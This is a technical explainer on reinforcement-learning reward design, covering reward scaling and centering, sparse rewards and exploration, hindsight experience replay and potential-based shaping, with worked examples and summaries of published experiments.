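The running deviation may not be needed. Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, ran PPO on standard robot tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Scaling the rewards more than doubled the average reward on Humanoid, Walker and Hopper, but multiplying by a constant worked as well as using the running deviation. On these tasks, then, the benefit seems to come from having rewards of a suitable size, with little gained by adapting the scale during training. They suggest that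 scaling helps because it brings the rewards closer to the critic's initial outputs, though they didn't establish this. The running deviation still avoids the need to find a suitable constant.

Normalising the critic's targets has a less predictable effect. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2020), a large comparison of design choices, found that this normalisation was crucial on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, helped slightly on Hopper and Ant, and significantly hurt performance on Walker2d. The paper suggests that it may change how fast the critic learns, and recommends testing it on each task.

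A policy-gradient method can also normalise returns by replacing each return G with (G − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the returns in the latest batch. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) proves that the policy update then stays the same if all rewards are multiplied by a positive constant or, in episodes of fixed length, if a constant is added to them. When nearly all returns in a batch are equal, σ is close to 0, and dividing by it turns tiny differences into large updates. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) found this problem in the training of language models.

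### Squashing large values

Normalisation divides large and small values by the same number. Squashing compresses large values more. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used version, in which the network learns h(value) with

h(x) = sign(x) × (√(|x| + 1) − 1) + εx

where ε is a small positive number. Leaving out the last term, h turns 100 into about 9 and 10,000 into about 99. To form a new target, the agent converts the estimate for the next state back into ordinary units, discounts it, adds the reward and applies h to the result. This preserves the order of rewards, so 100 points still beat 10.

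Squashing can still change the goal when outcomes are random. Suppose one action gives 100 or 0 with equal chance and another always gives 40. The first action gives 50 on average, but the network learns the average of the squashed outcomes, which is about 4.5 for the first action and 5.4 for the second. The agent therefore picks the action with the lower average reward. This problem doesn't arise in a deterministic game.

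A logarithm would squash values more than a square root does, but Dann and Thangarajah point out that it loses the guarantee that the estimates will converge, because the slope of its inverse, the exponential, has no upper limit. The square-root version keeps the slope of the inverse below 1/ε. But the guarantee requires γ to be smaller than 1 divided by the product of the steepest slopes of h and its inverse. For ε = 0.01 this product is 0.51 × 100 = 51, so the guarantee covers only discount factors below about 0.02. At the discount factors people use, the case for the square root is empirical. In an earlier experiment that Dann and Thangarajah describe, an agent that used a logarithm and clipped rewards performed about as well as DQN at γ = 0.96 but much worse at 0.99.

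DreamerV3, an agent from 2023 that learns a model of its environment and practises inside it, uses a logarithm in a way that avoids both difficulties. Its squashing function is called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Symlog turns 100 into 4.6 and a million into 13.8. DreamerV3 applies it to the agent's observations. For rewards and values, DreamerV3 uses the inverse of symlog to space out a fixed set of categories, which lie close together near 0 and far apart at large values. The network predicts a probability for each category, and the value estimate is the average of the categories weighted by these probabilities.

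With categories at 0, 1, 10 and 100, for example, the agent expresses a target of 40 as a weight of 2/3 on 10 and 1/3 on 100, because 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 100 = 40. The network learns these weights as it would in a classification task. The error signal for each category is the predicted probability minus the target weight, so it always lies between −1 and 1, however large the target is. Because the agent averages in ordinary units, it correctly values the gamble between 100 and 0 at 50.

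The categories must cover all the returns that occur. C51, an earlier agent that predicts categories, assumes returns between −10 and 10. Dann and Thangarajah doubt that evenly spaced categories could cover unclipped Atari scores without becoming too numerous or too coarse. DreamerV3 instead spaces its categories unevenly, which makes them less precise at large values.

### Subtracting the average reward

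In a continuing task with γ = 0.99, an average reward of 1 per step adds an offset of 100 to every value. Multiplying or dividing the rewards can't remove this offset. Reward centering removes it by subtracting a running estimate R̄ of the average reward from each reward. Naik and colleagues tested this on a queueing task in which the agent decides which jobs to accept. Ordinary Q-learning produced values of about 268 at γ = 0.99 and 1,434 at γ = 0.999, while the values with centering stayed below 0.6.

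The simplest estimate is a moving average of the rewards received. This is inaccurate if the agent explores with one policy while learning the values of another, as Q-learning does. Naik and colleagues give an example in which the policy under evaluation earns 0.25 per step but the policy that collects the data earns about 0.5. With γ = 0.99, the resulting error of 0.25 leaves an offset of 25 in every value. They therefore update the estimate with the value error instead:

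δ = r − R̄ + γV(s′) − V(s)

R̄ ← R̄ + ηαδ

Here α is the critic's step size and η is a constant. If the errors are positive on average, the rewards are better than the current estimates imply, so R̄ rises.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu, 2025) tested centering on 15 simulated robot tasks and six Atari games. Without centering, adding 100 to every reward in the robot tasks lowered performance in 59 of 60 combinations of task and algorithm, sometimes to below that of random actions. Centering made the algorithms insensitive to the added constant.

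Centering also helped with the original rewards. For Soft Actor-Critic, the mean improvement over the 15 robot tasks was 158 per cent, but almost all of that came from one task, Swimmer, which improved by 2,273 per cent. The mean over the other 14 was 7 per cent. For PPO, the mean improvement over all 15 was 8.5 per cent.

Wan and colleagues also compared three ways of centering. The update based on value errors worked best. The moving average was less effective but still helped, even for algorithms where its estimate is theoretically wrong. The third method, which subtracts the values of a few chosen reference states, helped on some tasks and hurt on others. With centering, Naik and colleagues had seen no loss of performance on small tasks as the discount factor γ approached 1. Wan and colleagues still found a loss on their larger tasks, but it was much smaller than without centering.

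In episodic tasks, centring can change the goal, as adding any constant to the rewards can. In Naik and colleagues' example, the agent receives −1 on every step until it reaches the exit, so subtracting the average makes every reward 0 and all policies equally good. De Asis and colleagues prevent this by correcting the last reward.

### When the scale changes during training

In any method that uses running statistics, the designer must choose how quickly to discard old data. The Atari game Asterix is an extreme test because its score counter resets after reaching a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art follows recent data, and when Schaul and colleagues used it in their ten-estimate agent, its scale jumped at these resets and performance collapsed repeatedly. Return-based scaling uses all data since the start of training and stayed stable, but it adapts slowly if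 the typical size of rewards changes permanently. *K-Score* (2026) proposes a compromise for policy-gradient methods, a filter that treats each return as a noisy measurement of a signal that drifts over time.

Rare rewards cause a related problem. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives on average once in 10,000 steps. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.01, so dividing by it turns the reward into about 100. PPO instead divides by the standard deviation of a running sum that spreads each reward over many steps, which gives about 14 with γ = 0.99. Before the first reward arrives, the deviation is 0 and the agent can't divide by it. Schaul and colleagues set a lower limit on the divisor, based on the noise in an untrained network. DreamerV3 divides the returns in its policy update by the range between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but never by less than 1. This limit avoids magnifying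 noise when rewards are rare, but it also leaves rewards that are too small uncorrected.

No single divisor can suit a task that contains both small and large rewards. Dann and Thangarajah showed this with a game called Ponglantis, which starts as Pong, with rewards of 1 and −1, and switches to another Atari game, Atlantis, once the agent has scored 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about 1,000 times larger. Pop-Art made no real progress beyond Pong, probably because its divisor, σ, grew as soon as the agent reached Atlantis, which left almost no learning signal for the Pong phase. Pop-Art still did poorly when Atlantis rewards were only 100 times larger, and it learned reliably only at a factor of 10. An agent with the square-root transform coped with a factor of about 100.

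Their agent splits each reward into parts between 0 and 1 (or between −1 and 0 for losses). The first part covers the first point, the second the next two points, the third the next four, and so on. A reward of 6.5 becomes 1, 1 and 0.875, since 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.875 = 6.5. The network learns a separate value for each part. When the agent chooses an action, it adds these values up with the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it still pursues the original total. Because each part has a similar influence on the network during training, the agent keeps learning from small rewards after it has found large ones. In Ponglantis it scored far higher than the other two agents. It also learned to win a version of Pong in which rewards double with each point scored, where both of the others failed. These results are averages of five runs. On six ordinary Atari games, it clearly beat both in three and lost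 to the square-root transform in one.

The table compares the main methods, assuming that the agent has no entropy bonus or other term with a fixed scale.

| Method | Does the goal stay the same? | Do larger rewards still count for more? | Drifting scale or rare rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | No, if rewards exceed the limits | Not beyond the limits | The limits never move, but rare rewards still give small values |
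| Pop-Art | Yes | Yes | Sudden large rewards can drown out small ones |
| Return-based scaling | Yes | Yes | Stable, but slow to adapt |
| Running deviation in PPO | Yes, once the divisor settles | Yes, at any one time | Magnifies rare rewards |
| Square-root transform | Only if outcomes are not random | Yes, but by less | Has no statistics that drift |
| Categories averaged in ordinary units | Yes, within their range | Yes, within their range | Large returns may fall outside the range |
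| Centering | In continuing tasks | Yes | The estimate of the average can lag behind |

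## Why is learning slow when rewards are rare?

Rescaling can't help an agent that has never received a reward, because any multiple of zero is still zero. The agent first has to find the reward by chance, which is the problem of exploration. It then has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the reward, which is called credit assignment. While successes are rare, each update uses very few of them and is therefore noisy.

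### Finding the reward

An agent has to open a combination lock by making 20 choices between two actions. A wrong choice ends the episode, and 20 right choices earn a reward of 1. If the agent chooses at random, it opens the lock with probability 1/2²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. The average episode lasts about two choices, so the first reward takes about 2.1 million choices on average.

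In a corridor where the agent starts 20 cells from the goal and a wrong action only moves it back one cell, random steps forward and back mostly cancel out. After t steps the agent is typically about √t cells from where it started, so reaching a goal N cells away takes on the order of N² steps. With a wall behind the starting cell, the exact average is N(N + 1), or 420 steps for this corridor. If a wrong action leaves the agent where it is, as in the running example, the average is only 2N, or 40 steps.

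| Effect of a wrong action | Average steps to the first reward, 20 moves away | Average steps to the first reward, 40 moves away |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays where it is | 40 | 80 |
| The agent moves back one cell | 420 | 1,640 |
| The agent returns to the start | 2.1 million | 2.2 trillion |

All three tasks give a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else, so sparsity can't explain the differences between them. The differences come from how much progress a mistake destroys. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (Liu and Brunskill, 2018) proves that a random walk visits every state reasonably often if each move can be undone by an equally likely move back, as in most grid worlds. Liu and Brunskill consider the lock similar in structure to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that sends the player back to the start after a death.

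Agents that use neural networks also struggle when rewards are rare. In *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019), PPO never collected a reward on the longer versions of a lock task with some randomness, though PPO with a novelty bonus eventually succeeded. *ReversedQ* (2026) uses a harder variant with two locks, one giving a reward of 0.25 and the other a reward of 1. An agent that opens the lower-reward lock first then has a reason to stop looking for the better one.

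### Learning from a success

Opening the lock once doesn't teach a Q-learning agent the combination. As in the corridor, the first success raises only the estimate for the last choice. The estimate for the nineteenth choice rises only when the agent reaches the last choice again, which happens about once in half a million episodes. The estimate for the eighteenth takes another quarter of a million episodes to rise, and so on. Even if the agent always takes the right action where it knows one, spreading the reward back to the first choice takes about another million episodes. An agent that stored the successful episode and updated its estimates from the last choice back to the first would need only one success to learn the combination.

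Credit assignment can also be hard when the reward is easy to find. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key early on to open a door much later, and random behaviour often achieves both, but with many irrelevant actions in between. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most methods give more credit to recent actions, so they reinforce whatever the agent did just before the reward. The survey therefore distinguishes delayed rewards, where an action may affect the outcome every time but only much later, from sparse rewards, where most actions make little or no difference to the outcome.

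Rare successes also make policy-gradient updates unreliable. If an agent succeeds in one episode out of 1,000 and updates its policy after every 1,000 episodes, 37 per cent of the batches contain no success and another 37 per cent contain exactly one. When there is only one, the policy gradient makes every action in that episode more probable, including the useless ones. The updates to useless actions would average out over many successes, but collecting those takes many episodes. Estimating this agent's success rate to within about 10 per cent of its value takes 100,000 episodes, compared with 100 for an agent that succeeds half the time.

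According to Pignatelli and colleagues, many studies have found that A2C, DQN and PPO struggle to learn from a few isolated successes, and that replaying the successes more often helps greatly. Replay adds no new experience, so these agents had already collected useful experience but failed to learn from it. In principle, if a failing agent's data contain enough successful episodes, the problem is credit assignment, not exploration, but nobody knows in general how many successes are enough.

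### Measuring how informative a reward is

In a task of fixed length, adding 1 to every reward makes a sparse reward dense without making the task easier. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue that the obstacle is a lack of information. They measure information by I(A; Z | S), the mutual information between the action A and the return Z given the state S. This is the number of bits that the action reveals about the return, averaged over the states that the agent visits. A task is information-sparse if this number is close to zero for every policy the agent might start with.

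For a random agent at the first choice of the lock, the return provides about one millionth of a bit of information about the action, because the return is almost certain to be 0 whichever action the agent takes. At the last choice it provides a full bit, because the action decides whether the return is 0 or 1, but the agent almost never gets that far. If every right choice earned 1 immediately, the return would also provide a full bit about the first choice, because it would always be 0 after a wrong choice and at least 1 after a right one.

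How informative a reward is also depends on what the agent can already do. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla, 2024) measures this by how much an update with that reward would improve the agent's current policy. In the simplest version of the formula, a reward scores well if it immediately favours the actions that are better for the real task, in states the agent now visits. A reward for the first right choice is informative at the start of training. Once the agent always makes that choice, it learns nothing more from that reward, and a reward for a later choice would be more useful.

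### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure difficulty by how hard a task is for a very simple learner. At each step, this learner tries every sequence of k actions. After each sequence it acts randomly until the episode ends, and it repeats this m times to get an average return. It then commits to the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. With A possible actions, the effective horizon is

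H = k + log_A(m)

for the k and m that find an optimal policy most cheaply. For an episode of T steps, the learner needs T² × A^H steps of experience in total.

For the lock, suppose k = 1. After a right first choice, random behaviour opens the lock once in 2¹⁹ tries, so m has to be about 2¹⁹ and H is about 1 + 19 = 20, which is no better than the full length of the task. If every right choice earned 1 immediately, trying each action once would show which was better, so m = 1 and H = 1.

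If all these rewards came at the end of the episode, H would still be 1, because the learner compares whole returns, regardless of when the rewards arrive. By this measure, delay alone doesn't make a task hard, but it can still slow down an agent that passes value estimates back one step at a time.

To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments from Atari, Procgen (a set of generated video games) and MiniGrid (a set of grid worlds). Episodes lasted between 10 and 200 steps. They built a complete table of states and transitions for each environment, with tens of millions of states in the largest, and computed its effective horizon. They then trained PPO and DQN for five million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 environments and DQN in 117.

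They compared the predicted and actual order of difficulty of the environments that each algorithm solved. They used rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Prediction based on | Rank correlation with PPO | Rank correlation with DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the episode and number of actions | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Time for random behaviour to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 |
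| Number of steps the agent must plan ahead, ignoring later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The correlation between the PPO and DQN results was 0.77, so the effective horizon predicted each algorithm's results about as well as the other algorithm's results did. Its predictions of the number of steps were still typically off by a factor of 31 for PPO and 67 for DQN. It predicted the speedup from reward shaping less well, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

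The experiment also suggests why random exploration works as often as it does. In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action that would be best if it behaved randomly from then on. PPO solved 80 of these 104 environments, but only 15 of the other 51.

The effective horizon is mainly useful for explaining results, because computing it requires a full table of the environment, which designers rarely have. It also does not account for generalisation, a neural network's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added a neural network to the simple learner and tested it in versions of the 155 environments where the previous action repeated at random a quarter of the time. The new learner solved 69 of them, compared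 with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85 per cent of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

### Why designers still choose sparse rewards

In many tasks, the designer cares about success or failure, such as whether a part is in the bin. In *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues argue that shaped rewards often compromise on this measure, and that writing them takes expertise in both the task and reinforcement learning. They mention a robot that learned to stack bricks from a reward formula with five complicated terms, which its designers had to weight carefully. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) gives a similar reason for training a robot with a binary reward, which is that a shaped reward may bias the robot towards worse behaviour.

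A sparse reward also gives an agent fewer ways to earn reward without doing the task. In the delivery game of Knox and colleagues, going back and forth over a coin would earn nothing if only deliveries were rewarded. But an agent can still exploit a binary reward if the test of success is flawed. A cleaning robot that is rewarded whenever its camera sees no dirt can earn the reward by covering the camera.

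### Hindsight experience replay

Hindsight experience replay (HER) keeps the binary reward but makes failed episodes useful for learning. If a robot tries to push a box to point A and the box ends up at point B, the episode still shows how to push a box to B. HER therefore stores the episode twice, once with the original goal and once with B as the goal, so that the second copy contains a success.

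For this to work, the policy and the value estimates must take the goal as an input, so that what the agent learns about B can help it with A. The program must also be able to take any state, identify a goal that the state achieves, and recompute the rewards for that goal. Finally, the learning algorithm must be able to learn from actions the agent chose while pursuing another goal, as Q-learning and DDPG can.

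Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate hindsight experience replay (HER) with a row of n bits, which the agent flips one at a time to match a target row. The reward is −1 until the rows match. Suppose the agent starts at 0000 with the target 1111 and flips two bits to reach 0101. Both rewards are −1, but when HER replays the attempt with 0101 as the target, the last reward becomes 0. DQN alone solved the task only up to 13 bits, while DQN with HER solved it up to 50 bits. A novelty bonus would not help much with 50 bits, because there are about 10¹⁵ possible rows and the agent could keep finding new ones almost forever without reaching the target.

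"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) also reports results for a simulated robot arm trained on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The reward was 0 when the object was close enough to the target and −1 otherwise. Over five runs, DDPG alone solved none of the tasks. With a novelty bonus, it made some progress on sliding only. With HER, it solved all three almost perfectly, although sliding required the best method of choosing substitute goals, which was to use positions the object reached later in the same episode.

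For the lifting task, the researchers initially started half of the training episodes with the box already in the gripper, because no method learned the task otherwise. An agent using HER can't learn much about moving a box from episodes in which the box never moves. The researchers later found that they didn't need to start episodes this way if some of the targets were on the table.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" (HER) also tested a reward based on the distance between object and target in place of the binary reward. With this reward, DDPG failed on all three tasks, with or without HER. The paper suggests two reasons. An agent can reduce the distance without getting the object within the required radius, and a penalty for pushing the box the wrong way can teach an agent that can't move it precisely not to touch it, which happened in some runs.

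This comparison doesn't show that binary rewards are better in general. The distance rewards were simple formulas, while earlier successes on difficult manipulation tasks had usually relied on more elaborate rewards. The distance rewards also replaced the success reward instead of adding to it, so the guarantee for potential shaping didn't apply. In the bit-flipping task, a distance reward does solve the problem.

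The lifting policy succeeded in two out of five trials on a physical robot. After retraining with noise added to the observations, it succeeded in all five.

Roboticists have continued to use hindsight experience replay (HER), for example in *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control Actor* (2023). It suits tasks where goals are positions or arrangements of objects, because almost any outcome is a possible goal. It is harder to apply to chess, because a lost position doesn't achieve some other goal the player cares about. Pignatelli and colleagues class HER as a remedy for sparsity but not for delay.

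Relabelling can also make luck look like skill. Suppose a wild throw lands in a certain bin one time in ten. HER relabels a throw with that bin as the goal only when it lands there, so the relabelled throws make a wild throw look like a sure way to hit the bin. Episodes in which the agent was aiming for the bin only partly correct this.

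## When do added rewards speed up learning without changing the goal?

Hindsight experience replay helps an agent learn more from a sparse reward by changing the goal attached to old episodes. Reward shaping adds rewards for progress, so the agent gets useful feedback before it first reaches the goal. But the agent may learn to collect the added rewards and never finish the task.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned rewards on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

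The same thing can happen in the corridor if the agent can also step back. If the designer adds a reward of 1 for every step forward and nothing for a step back, walking to the goal has a return of about 4.17, the same as with an extra 1 on every step. Stepping forward and back forever has a higher return of 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. This is a positive cycle because it brings the agent back to where it started with a net gain.

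Without discounting, the designer can remove the incentive to cycle by making the penalty for a step back equal to the reward for a step forward. With discounting, the two amounts have to differ slightly.

### Why potential shaping is safe

The general form of this correction is potential shaping, from *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. For a move from s to s′, it adds a reward of

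F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof that this preserves the ranking of policies takes a few lines. For an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the added rewards contribute this much to the return:

F(s₀, s₁) + γF(s₁, s₂) + γ²F(s₂, s₃) + …

= γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

= γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the episode ends in a terminal state with a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) is left. If the episode never ends, γᵀ shrinks towards 0 and the result is the same, provided the potentials are bounded.

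The total therefore depends only on the state where the agent starts. Since this holds for every episode, it also holds for the average over episodes under any policy. Under every policy, shaping lowers the value of a state s and the value of each action in it by the same amount, Φ(s), so advantages do not change.

The converse, that any other kind of added reward leads to a worse policy in some environment, assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transition probabilities or the original reward. In a known task, other additions can leave the best policy unchanged, as the penalty for standing still in the corridor's first cell did.

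### Stepping forward, stepping back and standing still

Let the potential in the corridor be minus the distance to the goal. The second cell is three steps away, so its potential is −3. From there, the added rewards are:

| Action | Calculation | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step forward | 0.9 × (−2) + 3 | 1.2 |
| Stand still | 0.9 × (−3) + 3 | 0.3 |
| Step back | 0.9 × (−4) + 3 | −0.6 |

The agent gets a reward even for standing still, and in the first cell this reward is larger, at 0.4 per step. An agent in the first cell has added rewards with a total value of 4 ahead of it, whatever it does. Waiting for one step multiplies that total by 0.9, which reduces it by 0.4, and the reward for standing still exactly makes up the difference. An agent that waits forever collects 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4, as much as one that walks to the goal.

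Waiting delays the original reward, and nothing makes up for the delay. If the agent waits one step and then walks, its return is 0.4 + 0.9 × 4.729, or about 4.656, compared with 4.729 if it walks at once. The difference of 0.073 is the same as it was without shaping.

Similarly, stepping back from the second cell and then forward again earns −0.6 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 0.57, the same as standing still for two steps.

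### Where the episode ends

The proof requires the potential to be 0 at the end of the episode. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can otherwise make an agent prefer a worse outcome. In its example, an agent chooses between two terminal states. The first gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With a discount factor of γ and a starting potential of 0, the first choice is worth 1000γ after shaping and the second is worth 100 + 10γ. The agent therefore prefers the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

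Setting the potential of the final state to 0 solves the problem, because the shaping reward on the last step then subtracts whatever potential the agent has built up on the way. This rule covers any state where an episode stops, including one where the agent runs out of time. If the agent passes through the same state in the middle of another episode, the state can keep its usual potential. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but that doesn't solve the problem because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials.

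This can result in a negative reward for reaching the goal. Suppose the corridor's potential is the number of steps already covered, so the four cells have potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The step into the goal then earns the original 1 minus 3, which is −2. The return for walking is still 0.729, and walking is still the best policy, but an agent that reaches the goal for the first time gets its lowest reward of the episode on that final step.

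### Safe potentials can still slow learning

Any potential leaves the goal unchanged, but whether it makes the task easier to learn depends on the potential. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that there is much less theory about how potentials affect ease of learning than about how they preserve the goal.

The four potentials below all leave the ranking of policies in the corridor unchanged.

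| Potential in the four cells | Rewards on the walk | Reward for standing still in each cell |
|---|---|---|
| −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 2 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, −2 | 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.18, 0.16, 0.14, 0.4 | 0, −0.02, −0.04, −0.06 |
| 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.073, −0.081, −0.09, −0.1 |

Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with all estimates at 0 and a step size of 0.5. With the first potential, if the agent stands still first, the reward of 0.4 raises its estimate for standing still to 0.2. The estimate for stepping forward is still 0, so the agent keeps standing still, and the estimate for standing still climbs towards 4. Only random exploration can make it step forward, and one step raises the estimate for stepping forward to only 0.65. Without shaping, the agent would have no reason to prefer standing still.

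The third potential avoids both this trap and the punishment at the goal. The agent gets a positive reward for every step forward and never for standing still, and the largest reward comes at the end.

The fourth potential consists of the optimal values. Each optimal action then immediately earns 0 and each suboptimal one immediately earns its advantage, which is negative, so the agent no longer has to look beyond the next reward. A designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent, but Ng, Harada and Russell concluded that a good potential should approximate them.

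They tested this on a grid without discounting, where each step gave a reward of -1 and one move in five went in a random direction. An agent heading for the goal should get about 0.8 steps closer per move, so they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 as the potential. This sped up learning, and so did using half that potential. Minus the distance suits this task because the true values are negative and become more negative farther from the goal. In the corridor, where the only reward is 1 at the goal, the true values are positive, so the same potential gives the agent a bad initial estimate of them.

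Adding potential-based shaping rewards is equivalent to starting Q-learning with different initial estimates. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from state s to s′. The other receives no shaping reward, but its initial estimate for every action in a state s is higher by Φ(s). The paper proves by induction that, given the same experience, both agents change their estimates by the same amount at every update. Both agents' errors contain the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which comes from the reward for the shaped agent and from the initial estimates for the other.

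The two sets of estimates always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any agent that chooses actions by comparing their estimates therefore behaves identically in both cases.

Wiewiora warns that a potential can slow or speed up learning in the same way as initial value estimates. When the estimates are too low, an agent may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. When they are too high, the actions it tries return less than estimated, so it moves on to untried ones, and in a deterministic environment the time is only polynomial. Wiewiora also advises people who store values in a table to set the initial values directly and skip the shaping rewards. That is harder with a neural network, because a designer can't easily set its initial outputs state by state, so shaping is still useful there.

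### The LavaCrossing experiments

In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) measured how much the choice of potential matters for PPO. Their main task, LavaCrossing, uses a 9 × 9 grid from MiniGrid. A line of lava with a single gap separates the agent from the goal, and the map changes every episode. Stepping into the lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed. The agent sees only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 square of cells around it and has no memory.

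They compared the plain sparse reward with three kinds of added reward. Two were based on potentials equal to −1 at the start and 0 at the goal, one using the straight-line distance and the other the length of the shortest path round the lava. The third rewarded any reduction in the straight-line distance but gave no penalty for moving away, as in the bicycle experiment. The learning score below is the average success rate over training, and the deaths are the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 of three million steps. Each figure covers ten runs.

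| Added reward | Learning score, 7 × 7 view | Learning score, 5 × 5 view | Early deaths, 7 × 7 view | Early deaths, 5 × 5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 22.5% | 18.7% |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 53.3% | 58.2% |
| Path-distance potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 28.9% | 43.0% |
| Bonus with no charge for moving away | 0.00 | not tested | 7.7% | not tested |

The path-distance potential beat the sparse reward with both views, although the result with the larger view was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0499, compared with 0.007 for the smaller view). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to learning.

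This fits the way the agents without shaping failed. After the early part of training, they rarely died but often ran out of time, and in 88 per cent of the episodes that timed out, they never crossed the lava line. They had trouble finding the gap, and only the path distance guides agents to it. With the larger view, agents trained on the straight-line potential ran out of time before crossing in 23 per cent of the final test episodes, compared with 6 per cent for those trained on the path distance.

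When the bonus came with no penalty for moving away, none of the ten runs learned LavaCrossing, and none of ten more learned SimpleCrossing, a version with a wall in place of the lava. The agents went round in loops. Moving to a neighbouring cell and back takes six actions, including turns, and gives a bonus of up to 0.118. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, this loop gives a discounted return of about 2, while reaching the goal gives at most 1.

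The early deaths follow from the rule about terminal states. Lava ends the episode, so its potential has to be 0, the same as the goal's, while every other cell has a negative potential. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns an added reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12 with the straight-line potential. Over a whole episode, the added rewards add up to the same total whether the agent dies or succeeds, so dying is never optimal, but an agent early in training hasn't learned that yet. The straight-line potential also points across the lava, which may be why it caused the most deaths.

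Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried lowering the straight-line potential of cells next to the lava, but it didn't help. This may be because a lower potential in those cells increases the reward for stepping from them into the lava and also makes the gap less attractive.

On SimpleCrossing, shaping could add little because the sparse reward alone gave learning scores of 0.89 and 0.94. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential clearly lowered the score, to 0.82. Every sparse run learned the task, but three of the ten path-distance runs never did. In those three, an episode that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal.

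The reward for standing still seemed the likely cause of the failures, so Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential, which turns that reward into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still failed. They suggest two other explanations, which they didn't test. The critic may be unable to learn values that depend on the agent's position when its input doesn't include that position, or the automatic reward normalisation may have interfered.

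These results come from two small grids and one set of PPO settings. Both potentials also use a map that the agent can't see, so some of the benefit may come from this extra information rather than the shaping itself.

### How much experience shaping can save

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai et al., 2022) analyses how much a rough estimate of the optimal values helps. It starts from an algorithm that explores systematically by adding a bonus proportional to H/√N for each action in each state, where N is the number of times the algorithm has tried that action there and H is the episode length. With rewards between 0 and 1, H is also the highest possible return from any state. The algorithm then acts as if these optimistic values were true, so it keeps trying actions until it has enough data to rule them out.

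An estimate Ṽ of the optimal values improves this in two ways, provided the true value of a state is never more than β times its estimate. First, a multiple of Ṽ can replace H in the bonus. If episodes last 100 steps but the states in some region are worth at most 5, the bonus there is about 20 times smaller. Because the bonus shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the agent then needs about 400 times fewer visits to bring it down to a given level.

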